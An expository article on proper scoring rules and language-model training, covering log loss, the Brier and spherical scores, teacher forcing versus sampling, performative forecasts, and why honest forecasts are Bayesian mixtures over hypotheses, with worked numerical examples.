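# Proper scoring rules and next-token prediction: why predictors should report mixtures, and what sampling changes

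## Next-token predictors and how they are scored

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from a training stage that minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, over trillions of words of text. Log loss grades a list of probabilities, but people who use these models read words that a program drew at random from such a list, often after altering the probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that debate about language models often conflates prediction during training on existing text with prediction during the generation of new text.

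### Tokens, context and forecast

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" and "everything" are likely to come next and "of" and "wasn't" are not. The text so far is called the context. The probabilities of all the possible next words make up the forecast, also called the predictive distribution.

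The real unit is the token, which is usually a word or a piece of a word. No list of whole words could be complete, because new names and technical terms keep appearing. Developers therefore derive the list of tokens from data, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whereas English, which dominates the training text, is closer to one token per word. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a vocabulary in which some tokens span several words.

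A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Some are larger, such as the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, which *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists at 262,144 tokens, compared with 128,000 for DeepSeek-3.2. A forecast is therefore a list of perhaps a hundred thousand numbers or more, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes a new list at every position in the text.

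The computation runs through the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of them. The last layer of the network outputs a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v, the probability of v is

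p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with a vocabulary of only four words. The table gives their logits and probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for". Its last column, which uses natural logarithms, shows the loss that the forecast would incur if that word came next.

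| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log loss if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and the gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely as "the", whatever the other logits are. Softmax also gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, even if the continuation is absurd.

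### Log loss, for a token and for a document

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the token that occurred. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Textbooks usually derive the same quantity from cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. To compute it, one multiplies each token's true probability by the logarithm of its forecast probability, adds up the products over the vocabulary, and reverses the sign. In a training text the next token is known, so its true probability is taken to be 1 and every other token's to be 0. The sum then reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the token that actually came next.

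Log loss grades the whole forecast, even though only one number out of a hundred thousand enters the formula, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Any probability assigned to tokens that did not occur is unavailable for the token that did. Similar contexts also recur across a large body of text with different continuations. If "all" follows one and "the" follows another, a forecast that gives "the" too little probability will score well on the first and badly on the second. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

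The loss depends only on the forecast and the token in the text. Calculating it does not require the model to pick a token. If the forecast gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" occurs, the loss is 0.82, whether a random draw from that forecast would have produced "all" or "that".

The step from tokens to documents rests on the chain rule of probability. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on up to xₙ,

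P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". This is an identity and involves no approximation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log loss on a document is the sum of the log losses on its tokens. In the textbook example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, once "all" stands in the context, gives "the" 0.77. The two-token continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.34. Its loss is 1.08, which is the 0.82 for "all" plus 0.26 for "the". Summing once more, over documents, gives the loss on an entire collection, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets it out. Training programs generally report the average per token, which changes only the scale.

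Predicting one token at a time does not limit what a model can represent. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, point out that a full set of next-token forecasts determines exactly one probability distribution over complete texts. Conversely, Bachmann and Nagarajan note that for every distribution over texts, however much planning went into them, some next-token predictor reproduces it. This does not establish whether training will find that predictor.

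### Pretraining on existing text

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses existing text, most of it from the web. Other common sources are books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. According to Barolo, 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three trillion tokens is modest by current standards; Motif 3 was trained on about 12.5 trillion.

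Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After each guess, right or wrong, the first player reveals the correct word, and the guesser continues from the correct text. In pretraining, the model computes a forecast at each position, instead of a guess, from the true tokens up to that point. The training program then computes the loss on the true next token. After that, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, "we ignore what the model predicted" and continue with the correct text. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

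During pretraining, a forecast does not affect the contexts that follow it. If the model puts 0.9 on "the" and the author wrote "all", the next context ends in "all". This speeds up training, because the true text is available from the start and the network can compute the forecasts for every position of a passage in a single pass. A mask keeps each forecast from using later tokens. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

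Scheduled sampling is one exception to teacher forcing. The training program replaces some of the true earlier tokens with tokens from the model. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, tried this while training a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy on a set of school-level word problems was 46.4%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary teacher forcing, and on three other sets the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other. Their own variant, which replaces each true token in the input with a blend of that token and the model's forecast for its position, reached 49.3% on the word problems. Both methods change only the input, and the loss still compares each forecast with the true next token. *Soft Teacher Forcing* describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for transformers, the type of network behind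 most language models, in pretraining as well as afterwards.

Constant access to the correct text during training can keep a model from learning a task, as Bachmann and Nagarajan showed with a small puzzle. The model receives a jumbled list of the links in a star-shaped network, where several paths run outward from one centre, along with the name of a goal at the end of one path. It must output the path from the centre to the goal. During training the true path so far is always in the context, so the model can predict each step after the first by finding the link that leaves the last point and copying its far end. Once it has learned this shortcut, too little training signal remains for it to learn the first step, the only one that depends on knowing which path reaches the goal. Transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, both failed at the puzzle, even on new examples of the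 same kind they had trained on.

Log loss would have given a better score to a forecast that put all its probability on the correct first step than to the forecasts these networks produced, so the scoring rule was not at fault. Training did not reach that better forecast. Results about which forecast earns the best expected score describe the target of training, but how close a given model comes to it has to be measured.

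### Generation as a separate loop

To produce text, a program runs the trained network in a loop. The network computes a forecast from the context. The program may adjust that forecast, most often by dividing the logits by a chosen number, called the temperature, before softmax, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities and appends it to the context. The loop repeats until the program draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

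With the textbook's numbers, the loop might draw "all", which has probability 0.44. The context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the network's next forecast gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If the loop had drawn "your" instead, which would happen about one time in seven, the next forecast would have started from "So long and thanks for your", and the text would have continued differently. The loop doesn't calculate a loss or change the parameters.

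Training a network does not determine the rule for choosing a token, so the designer must pick one. One option, called greedy decoding, is to always take the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin find the resulting text generic and often repetitive. They also find problems with plain random draws. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to spoil sentences. Adjustments to random sampling are meant to reduce this problem.

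Trauger and Tewari treat the predictor and the decoding rule as separate mathematical objects and ask which rule suits which goal. If the forecasts are correct, sampling from them without adjustment produces texts with the same frequencies as the source. This sampling is not optimal when the goal is a single right answer, because any probability of choosing an inferior answer lowers the expected result. No single rule is best for both goals, so a program that departs from the forecast is not necessarily malfunctioning.

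A base model has only been pretrained, but most people use models that have also been post-trained. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two stages. Instruction tuning continues training with log loss on a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses reinforcement learning or a related method, along with judgements about which of two responses is better, to make the preferred kind of response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model typically generates responses and is trained on the rewards they receive, so the sampled text does affect training. The argument from proper scoring therefore no longer applies directly, and it applies most cleanly to base models.

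### Two writers

A small example shows how these pieces interact. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "a" and "b", and each text is written entirely by one of two writers. Writer A produces 60% of the texts and writer B the other 40%. At each step, A writes "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, while B writes "a" with probability 0.1 and "b" with probability 0.9. Given the writer, each step is independent of the others.

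The texts carry no signature. A model that trains on them gets the letters and nothing else, so the identity of the writer is a latent variable, a fact that shapes the text without appearing in it. "A is writing" and "B is writing" are two hypotheses about that fact. Before any letter has appeared, the overall chance that a text begins with "a" is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Someone who knows both writers' habits but not which of them is writing would assign a probability of 0.58, which neither writer ever uses.

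When a model forecasts the first token and a program draws a token and appends it to the context, three questions arise. The first is whether the forecast is honest, meaning that the model outputs 0.58 for "a" when the available information supports 0.58. The second is whether the program draws "a" 58% of the time, or whether some adjustment makes it more or less frequent. The third is whether the drawn "a" is evidence about anything, given that a random number generator put it there and neither writer did.

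## Why a proper score rewards an honest probability

A forecaster who believes the probability of "a" is 0.58 could still report another number. Whether that would improve the forecaster's expected score depends on the scoring rule, and some rules that look reasonable give the best expected score for a report of 1. The problem is an old one in meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probabilistic forecasts in 1950. In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good described the general idea of a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their honest probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

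### The definition

Write q for the probabilities the forecaster believes, p for the probabilities in the report, and v for the outcome. A scoring rule assigns a loss L(p, v) to each combination of report and outcome. Someone who believes q expects the report p to cost

L(p, q) = Σ q(v) L(p, v),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The rule is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses, which reverses the signs and changes nothing else.

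The definition concerns expected loss, so an exaggerated report can score better on a single occasion. If "a" occurs, a report of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105, while a report of 0.58 has a log loss of 0.545. The exaggerated report has the higher loss when "b" occurs.

For a neural network, q can be the token frequencies in the training text instead of a psychological belief. The best forecast for a context then matches how often each token follows it.

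### Proofs for three rules

For log loss, the expected cost of reporting p splits into two parts:

−Σ q(v) log p(v) = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)].

The first part is the entropy of q, which measures how uncertain the outcome is and does not depend on the report p. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, the only part the forecaster can change. The negative of the divergence is Σ q(v) log [p(v)/q(v)], taken over the outcomes with q(v) above zero. Since log x is never more than x − 1, this is at most Σ [p(v) − q(v)] over the same outcomes. That sum is at most zero, because q adds up to 1 over those outcomes and p to at most 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when p = q.

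With q = 0.58 for "a", the expected log loss of an honest report is the entropy, 0.680 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Reporting 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.58 × 0.105 + 0.42 × 2.303 = 1.028 nats, so the exaggeration adds 0.348 nats.

The Brier loss is the squared difference between the reported probability and what happened, with 1 standing for "a" and 0 for "b". If the belief is q and the report is r, its expected value is

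(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes at r = q. An honest 0.58 costs 0.244 and a report of 0.9 costs 0.346. With more than two outcomes, one adds up the squared differences over all of them, and the expected loss becomes Σ (p(v) − q(v))² plus a term that depends only on q. (Applied to two outcomes, this version gives exactly twice the figures above.)

The spherical score divides the probability of the outcome that occurred by the length of the whole probability vector, √Σ p(w)². Its expected value under q is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. *DeciForm* (2026), a paper on models that choose from a set of candidates, uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that this expected value is highest when p points in the same direction as q. Two probability vectors that point in the same direction are identical, so the maximum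 is at p = q.

### Rules that reward exaggeration

The simplest score is the probability that the report gave to the outcome. This linear score is improper. Under a belief of 0.58, a report of r scores 0.58r + 0.42(1 − r) = 0.42 + 0.16r on average, which is highest at r = 1.

Zero-one accuracy gives a point when the outcome rated most probable in the report occurs. It fails more mildly than the linear score, with which people often group it. A forecaster who believes 0.58 expects to earn 0.58 on average from any report above 0.5, so exaggerating scores the same as reporting honestly. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class the rule as proper but not strictly proper. The table compares the rules for this forecaster.

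| Report for "a" | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical score | Linear score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.680 | 0.244 | 0.716 | 0.513 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 1.028 | 0.346 | 0.623 | 0.564 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.58 |

Lower is better in the two loss columns, and higher is better in the others. A small correction makes the linear score proper. Written as a reward, the Brier score is 2p(v) − Σ p(w)², up to a constant, which is twice the linear score minus a penalty that grows as the report becomes more concentrated.

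### Hedging is not timidity

Hedging here means spreading probability over outcomes in proportion to one's belief in them. Strictly proper scores reward this, but they penalize a report that is vaguer than the belief. In the table, a report of 0.5 does worse than 0.58, though only slightly, because the belief is so close to even. Someone who had good reason to believe 0.9 but cautiously reported 0.58 would expect a log loss of 0.577 nats instead of 0.325. This understatement adds 0.252 nats, somewhat less than the 0.348 added by the opposite mistake of reporting 0.9 when the belief is 0.58. Under the Brier loss, either mistake adds 0.102.

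Forecasters often use "hedging" to mean reporting something other than one's belief to protect one's score, rather than reporting an honest mixture. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, uses the word this way when it says that proper rules discourage hedging. Under either meaning, the best report is the forecaster's actual belief.

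Information also lowers the expected loss. Someone who learned which of the two writers was at work could honestly report 0.9 or 0.1 and would expect to lose only 0.325. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them statistically consistent with what happens.

### All proper rules come from convex curves

The log, Brier and spherical scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how McCarthy characterised the family for finite sets of outcomes in 1956 and others later extended the result to continuous quantities. Leonard Savage made it part of a theory of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version.

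Suppose there are two outcomes and a higher score is better. Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes the first outcome has probability q and reports q. For a fixed report r, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line, because it is an average of the scores for the two outcomes with weights q and 1 − q. If honesty is optimal, the line for r touches the curve G at q = r and never rises above it. A curve that has such a line at every point is convex, and the lines are its tangents.

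The argument also runs backwards. Take any convex curve, and pay the forecaster according to the tangent at the reported probability, with the tangent's height at 1 as the payment if "a" occurs and its height at 0 as the payment if "b" does. The resulting rule is proper. In symbols, the expected score of report r under belief q is

G(r) + G′(r)(q − r),

and the loss from misreporting is the vertical gap between this line and the curve at q. For the log score, G is the negative of the entropy. At r = 0.9 the curve has height −0.325 and slope 2.197. Following the tangent back to q = 0.58 gives −0.325 − 0.32 × 2.197 = −1.028, the same cost as before with its sign reversed.

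A rule is strictly proper exactly when its curve has no straight stretches. The Brier score comes from the sum of the squared probabilities, and the spherical score comes from the square root of that sum. Zero-one accuracy comes from the largest probability, whose graph for two outcomes is a V with straight sides, which is why it gives reports of 0.58 and 1 the same score.

### Why language models use log loss

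Many scoring rules reward honesty, but pretraining almost always uses log loss, partly because it is local. A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from versions that rescale it or add amounts that do not depend on the report. José Bernardo published a proof in 1979.

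Suppose the score is s(p(v)), where s is smooth. The forecaster maximises Σ q(v) s(p(v)) while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, so at the best report q(v) s′(p(v)) must be the same for every outcome. If the honest report p = q is to be the best one, x s′(x) must take the same value at the probabilities of any two outcomes. With three outcomes, we can fix one probability and vary another, letting the third absorb the difference. Hence x s′(x) is constant, and s is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. The argument does not apply with only two outcomes, because fixing one probability fixes the other, and every rule is then local in effect.

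Locality matters most for complete texts. A Brier score for whole documents requires adding up the squared probabilities of all possible texts, and there are too many for any program to do this. Log loss needs only the probability of the actual text, which we can compute with the chain rule. At a single position, this advantage mostly disappears because softmax has already computed the probability of every token.

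Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, used that fact to train models with token-by-token Brier and spherical losses. Since next-token forecasts determine the distribution over whole texts, these losses have the same ideal solution as log loss. They first trained transformers from scratch on two translation datasets and one of news summaries. The models trained with log loss learned fastest and had the best final results on all three, followed by those trained with the spherical loss and then the Brier loss. Earlier work had tuned the settings for log loss, which may have contributed to its advantage.

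The gradients suggest a further reason to prefer log loss. When a forecast is uniform over K tokens, as it roughly is at the start of training, *DeciForm* shows that the spherical loss has a gradient √K times smaller than that of log loss. For a vocabulary of 32,000, this is a factor of about 179. Differentiating the Brier loss in the same way gives a factor of K/2, or 16,000. Common optimisers rescale gradients and can largely cancel a uniform shrinkage, but this shrinkage varies with the forecast. The Brier loss pushes up the logit of the true token by an amount proportional to that token's probability, so a model trained on it learns least when it gave the true token a very low probability. If that probability was 0.001, the push is at most 0.004, compared with 0.999 under log loss.

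Shao and colleagues got better results when they trained models partly on log loss and then switched to another loss, keeping the total number of steps the same. On English-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier loss and to 28.07 with the spherical loss. The gains were larger when they tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model released in 2023, to follow instructions. Its English-German score rose from 25.42 to 29.15 with the Brier loss. For the larger LLaMA-13B, the same change raised the English-German score only from 29.35 to 29.54, but it raised the Chinese-English score from 16.27 to 19.99.

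These results do not show that the forecasts became more honest. BLEU scores text that a search procedure chose using the forecasts. In the smaller English-German model, the log score fell markedly while BLEU and the Brier score rose. Two strictly proper rules both give the perfect forecast the best expected score, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

Later work has continued to explore alternatives to log loss, mostly in unusual designs. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes training on altered contexts, with any strictly proper score for the true next token. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) worked with models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors that stand for tokens. A common loss for such models compares the true token's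 vector with an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the forecast. Different forecasts can produce the same average, and in one of their examples two forecasts have the same vector loss, but half the Brier loss is 0.27 for one and 0.57 for the other. Continued training with the Brier loss produced more predictable text, as measured by perplexity, than continued training with either the vector loss or log loss.

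In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced log loss for the main network with the energy score. Their model predicts a vector that encodes several tokens, and it can draw such vectors but cannot compute their probabilities. The energy score is a strictly proper rule that rewards draws for being close to the true vector and for being spread out from one another. To evaluate the model, they estimated the Brier score from two draws, adding a point for each draw that matches the real text and subtracting a point if the draws match each other. The expected value of this estimate is exactly 2p(v) − Σ p(w)². Without the subtraction, it would be the linear score again, and a model that always produced its most likely output would do best. On ordinary language models, a measure built from such estimates had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss.

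### A forecaster who wants something else

The proofs assume that the forecaster minimises expected loss, and a forecaster with a different goal may do better by misreporting. Suppose a contest gives a prize for any log loss below 0.5 on the next letter. A forecaster who believes one letter has probability 0.58 and reports that honestly never wins, because the loss is at least 0.545. Reporting 0.9 for that letter would win the prize 58% of the time. Weather services face a subtler version of this problem when they rate forecasters by improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

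Pretraining fits the assumption fairly well, because gradient descent works directly on average loss. But developers sometimes change the target on purpose. Label smoothing mixes the observed outcome with a uniform distribution to prevent overconfidence. With 100 possible outcomes and 10% smoothing, the best report for an outcome that is certain is 0.901 instead of 1. The 2024 experiments showed that the rules differ in how much they penalize ignoring the smoothing and reporting 1. The expected loss is infinite under the log score, but the expected Brier score falls only from 0.8119 to 0.8020 and the spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010. Strict propriety determines where the optimum is, but training is only weakly driven toward it when the score changes so little nearby.

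### Forecasts that influence their outcomes

McCarthy's 1956 paper stated another assumption, that the forecaster cannot influence the event. A published forecast of a bank run or a traffic jam may violate this assumption. Researchers call forecasts that influence the event performative.

Suppose, in the running example, that the report r influences the letter, so that the actual probability of "a" becomes 0.58 + 0.5(r − 0.58). Only a report of 0.58 then matches the resulting probability. But the expected Brier loss is 0.29 − 0.08r, which is lowest at r = 1. By reporting certainty, the forecaster raises the actual probability to 0.79 and lowers the expected loss from 0.244 to 0.21. The report is wrong by 21 percentage points, but it makes the letter easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. With a weaker influence of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the best report is 0.607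 and the resulting probability is 0.585.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if it equals the probability that results from making it. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, not only the Brier score, there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which another report scores better. They also proved that, under mild conditions on how the report's influence varies, the best report is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under a quadratic score differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

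Honesty may not determine which forecast to publish either. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each become accurate once published. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank probably survives, to the 90% forecast.

Better scoring rules help only a little. With two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error arbitrarily small, but only if the stakes vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. An error near two thirds might cost millions of dollars, while the same error near one half might cost a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule removes the error. When the prediction has only a small influence on the outcome, the smallest possible error is roughly proportional to that influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,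 Chan (2022) also found a simple class of rules that deters manipulation in a model with two outcomes.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting each possible response separately, such as traffic if drivers change route and traffic if they don't, can guarantee that a correct forecast exists, provided the forecast acts only through the response. It does not guarantee that the forecaster will report it. In an example the paper adapts from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. By reporting 20% for the better option, the forecaster steers the choice to the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.19. The false forecast is never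 tested because the better option isn't chosen. The paper proves that scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the outcomes it produced is a sound remedy, since it removes the reward for making the world more predictable.

Pretraining on existing text avoids the problem because people wrote the text before the model made its forecasts. Influence can return if a developer trains repeatedly on text that earlier versions of the model helped to shape, but the text is still fixed within each round. Procedures of this kind fit the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities constant, then update those probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues show that they lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. In the example with an influence of 0.5, a model that first reported 1 would move to 0.79, then to 0.685 and 0.633, and would approach 0.58.

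## Why the honest forecast is a weighted mixture of hypotheses

In the two-writer example, the honest first forecast of 0.58 for "a" is an average of the two writers' forecasts, weighted by how likely each writer is. Later honest forecasts are also weighted averages, but the weights change as letters appear.

### Deriving the mixture

Write x for the text so far, v for a possible next token and h for a hypothesis about what produces the text. If exactly one of the hypotheses is true, the law of total probability gives

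P(v | x) = Σ P(h | x) P(v | h, x),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. The factor P(v | h, x) is the forecast of someone who knew that h was true. The weight P(h | x) is the posterior probability of h, meaning its probability given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(h | x) = P(h) P(x | h) / Σ P(g) P(x | g),

with the sum over all the hypotheses g. P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before any text appears, and P(x | h) is the probability that the text so far would have if h were true. The resulting average is the posterior mixture. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note that forecasting by conditioning on the past in this way is optimal in expected log loss.

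Suppose the first letter is an "a" that one of the writers really wrote. Multiplying each prior by the probability of an "a" gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for B. Dividing by their sum, 0.58, raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.931. The forecast that the next letter is "a" becomes

0.931 × 0.9 + 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.845.

If the first letter had been "b", A's probability would have fallen to 0.143 and the forecast to 0.214. Each "a" multiplies the odds on A by 9 and each "b" divides them by 9, so after "ab" the forecast is back to 0.58. After "aa" the forecast is 0.893, close to A's own 0.9.

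The average is over probabilities. Averaging the two writers' logits with the same weights would give 0.608 for the first letter instead of 0.58.

A network can learn the mixture from texts that aren't labelled by author. Because log loss is strictly proper, the mixture is the unique minimiser of the training loss if the hidden facts behind the texts come from a fixed prior, as Feder and Urbanke show in *Learning Source Structure* (2026).

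### Three policies for the first letter

The table compares the mixture with two other policies. In the first, a forecaster who suspects that A is writing reports A's forecast. In the second, the forecaster picks a writer at random, choosing A with probability 0.6, and reports that writer's forecast. The losses for the random policy are averages over the choice of writer. The last column shows how often a program that draws its letter from the reported forecast would produce an "a".

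| Policy | Report for "a" | Loss if "a" occurs | Loss if "b" occurs | Expected loss | Chance of drawing "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.58 |
| Likelier writer | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.028 | 0.90 |
| Random writer | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.984 | 1.424 | 1.169 | 0.58 |

The random policy has the highest expected loss, yet it draws "a" exactly as often as the mixture does, so someone who saw only the first letters drawn under the two policies could not tell them apart. Ortega and colleagues point out that drawing a hypothesis and then a token from its forecast is a valid way to sample from the mixture, and that it is easier when there are too many hypotheses to sum over.

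The scores differ because log loss applies to the reported probabilities. The random policy picks the real writer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and its expected loss is then 0.325. The other 48% of the time, it confidently reports the wrong writer's habits, and its expected loss is 2.083. The mixture avoids these large losses. Whichever letter occurs, the mixture's loss is lower than the random policy's average loss, because the logarithm of an average is greater than the average of the logarithms.

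Other strictly proper rules also penalise random reports. The random policy's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses from reporting 0.9 and from reporting 0.1, and both are higher than the expected loss from reporting 0.58. Under the Brier rule, the random policy has an expected loss of 0.397, compared with 0.244 for the mixture.

### A bound for every text

The results so far concern expected loss, but the mixture also has a guarantee that holds for each individual text. By the chain rule, the probability that the mixture gives a whole text is

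M(x) = Σ P(h) P(x | h).

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them, P(h) P(x | h). Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x | h) + ln(1/P(h)).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on the text, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of predicting with h alone. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/P(h)). This bound is 0.511 nats for A and 0.916 nats for B, regardless of the text's length or author.

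If B writes 100 letters, 10 "a" and 90 "b", then B's forecasts lose 32.5 nats in total. The mixture loses at most 33.4. A forecaster who committed to A because A was more likely at the start loses 208.3.

The mixture's loss minus that of h is exactly ln(P(h | x)/P(h)), the logarithm of the factor by which the text has multiplied the probability of h. This difference reaches the bound only if h becomes certain. After a single "a", the mixture has lost 0.439 nats more than A's forecasts, out of a possible 0.511. The bound grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With a million equally likely ones, it is 13.8 nats for an entire text.

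If the hypotheses are all the possible biases of a coin, each has a prior probability of zero and the bound is infinite. But a similar calculation for a uniform prior shows that after n tosses the mixture's total loss is at most ln(n + 1) above that of the best bias in hindsight. For 256 tosses this limit is about 5.5 nats, or 0.02 per toss.

### Conditionalisation and expected accuracy

Philosophers have used proper scores to argue that people should revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which they call conditionalising. Someone who conditionalises on some evidence sets their credence (degree of belief) in each proposition to their earlier credence in it given that evidence, as the forecaster did on seeing an "a". Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that under certain conditions conditionalising has a higher expected accuracy than any other updating rule.

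One argument for updating credences by conditional probability compares plans made before the evidence arrives. A plan specifies which credences to adopt after each possible piece of evidence. Its expected score is a sum with one term for each piece of evidence, and each term depends only on the credences planned for that case. The best plan therefore optimises each case separately. Once the evidence is fixed, the relevant probabilities are the conditional ones, and under a strictly proper score, only reporting those probabilities gives the best expected score.

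Before seeing the first letter, a forecaster who plans to conditionalise on it will give "a" a probability of 0.845 or 0.214 at the second position, depending on what the first letter is. The expected log loss at the second position is 0.469 nats. If the forecaster instead plans to adopt the forecast of whichever writer looks more likely after the first letter, 0.9 or 0.1, the expected loss is 0.501 nats. If the forecaster plans to ignore the first letter and stay at 0.58, it is 0.680 nats.

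The argument's three main premises are that accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, that people should choose the plan with the highest expected accuracy by their current credences, and that the evidence will be exactly one true proposition from a list of mutually exclusive ones known in advance. Critics have especially questioned the last two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys the debate.

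Some decision theorists think it can be rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow showed in 2022 that if one replaces expected utility and strict propriety with versions that allow such caution, the expected-accuracy argument supports an updating rule other than conditioning. This objection has little force for pretraining, which minimises average loss by design. In 2020, Briggs and Pettigrew published an argument for conditioning that doesn't use the premise about expected accuracy. They showed that for anyone who plans to update in another way, there is another prior and plan with greater total accuracy in every possible state of the world. Their proof requires the score to be additive and continuous as well as strictly proper.

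Another gap is that making a good plan does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it later. Leitgeb and Pettigrew addressed this in 2010 by having the person choose new credences after the evidence arrives, using the old credences but counting only the possibilities in which the evidence is true. Conditionalising is again the unique best choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow found that this version also works for risk-averse people.

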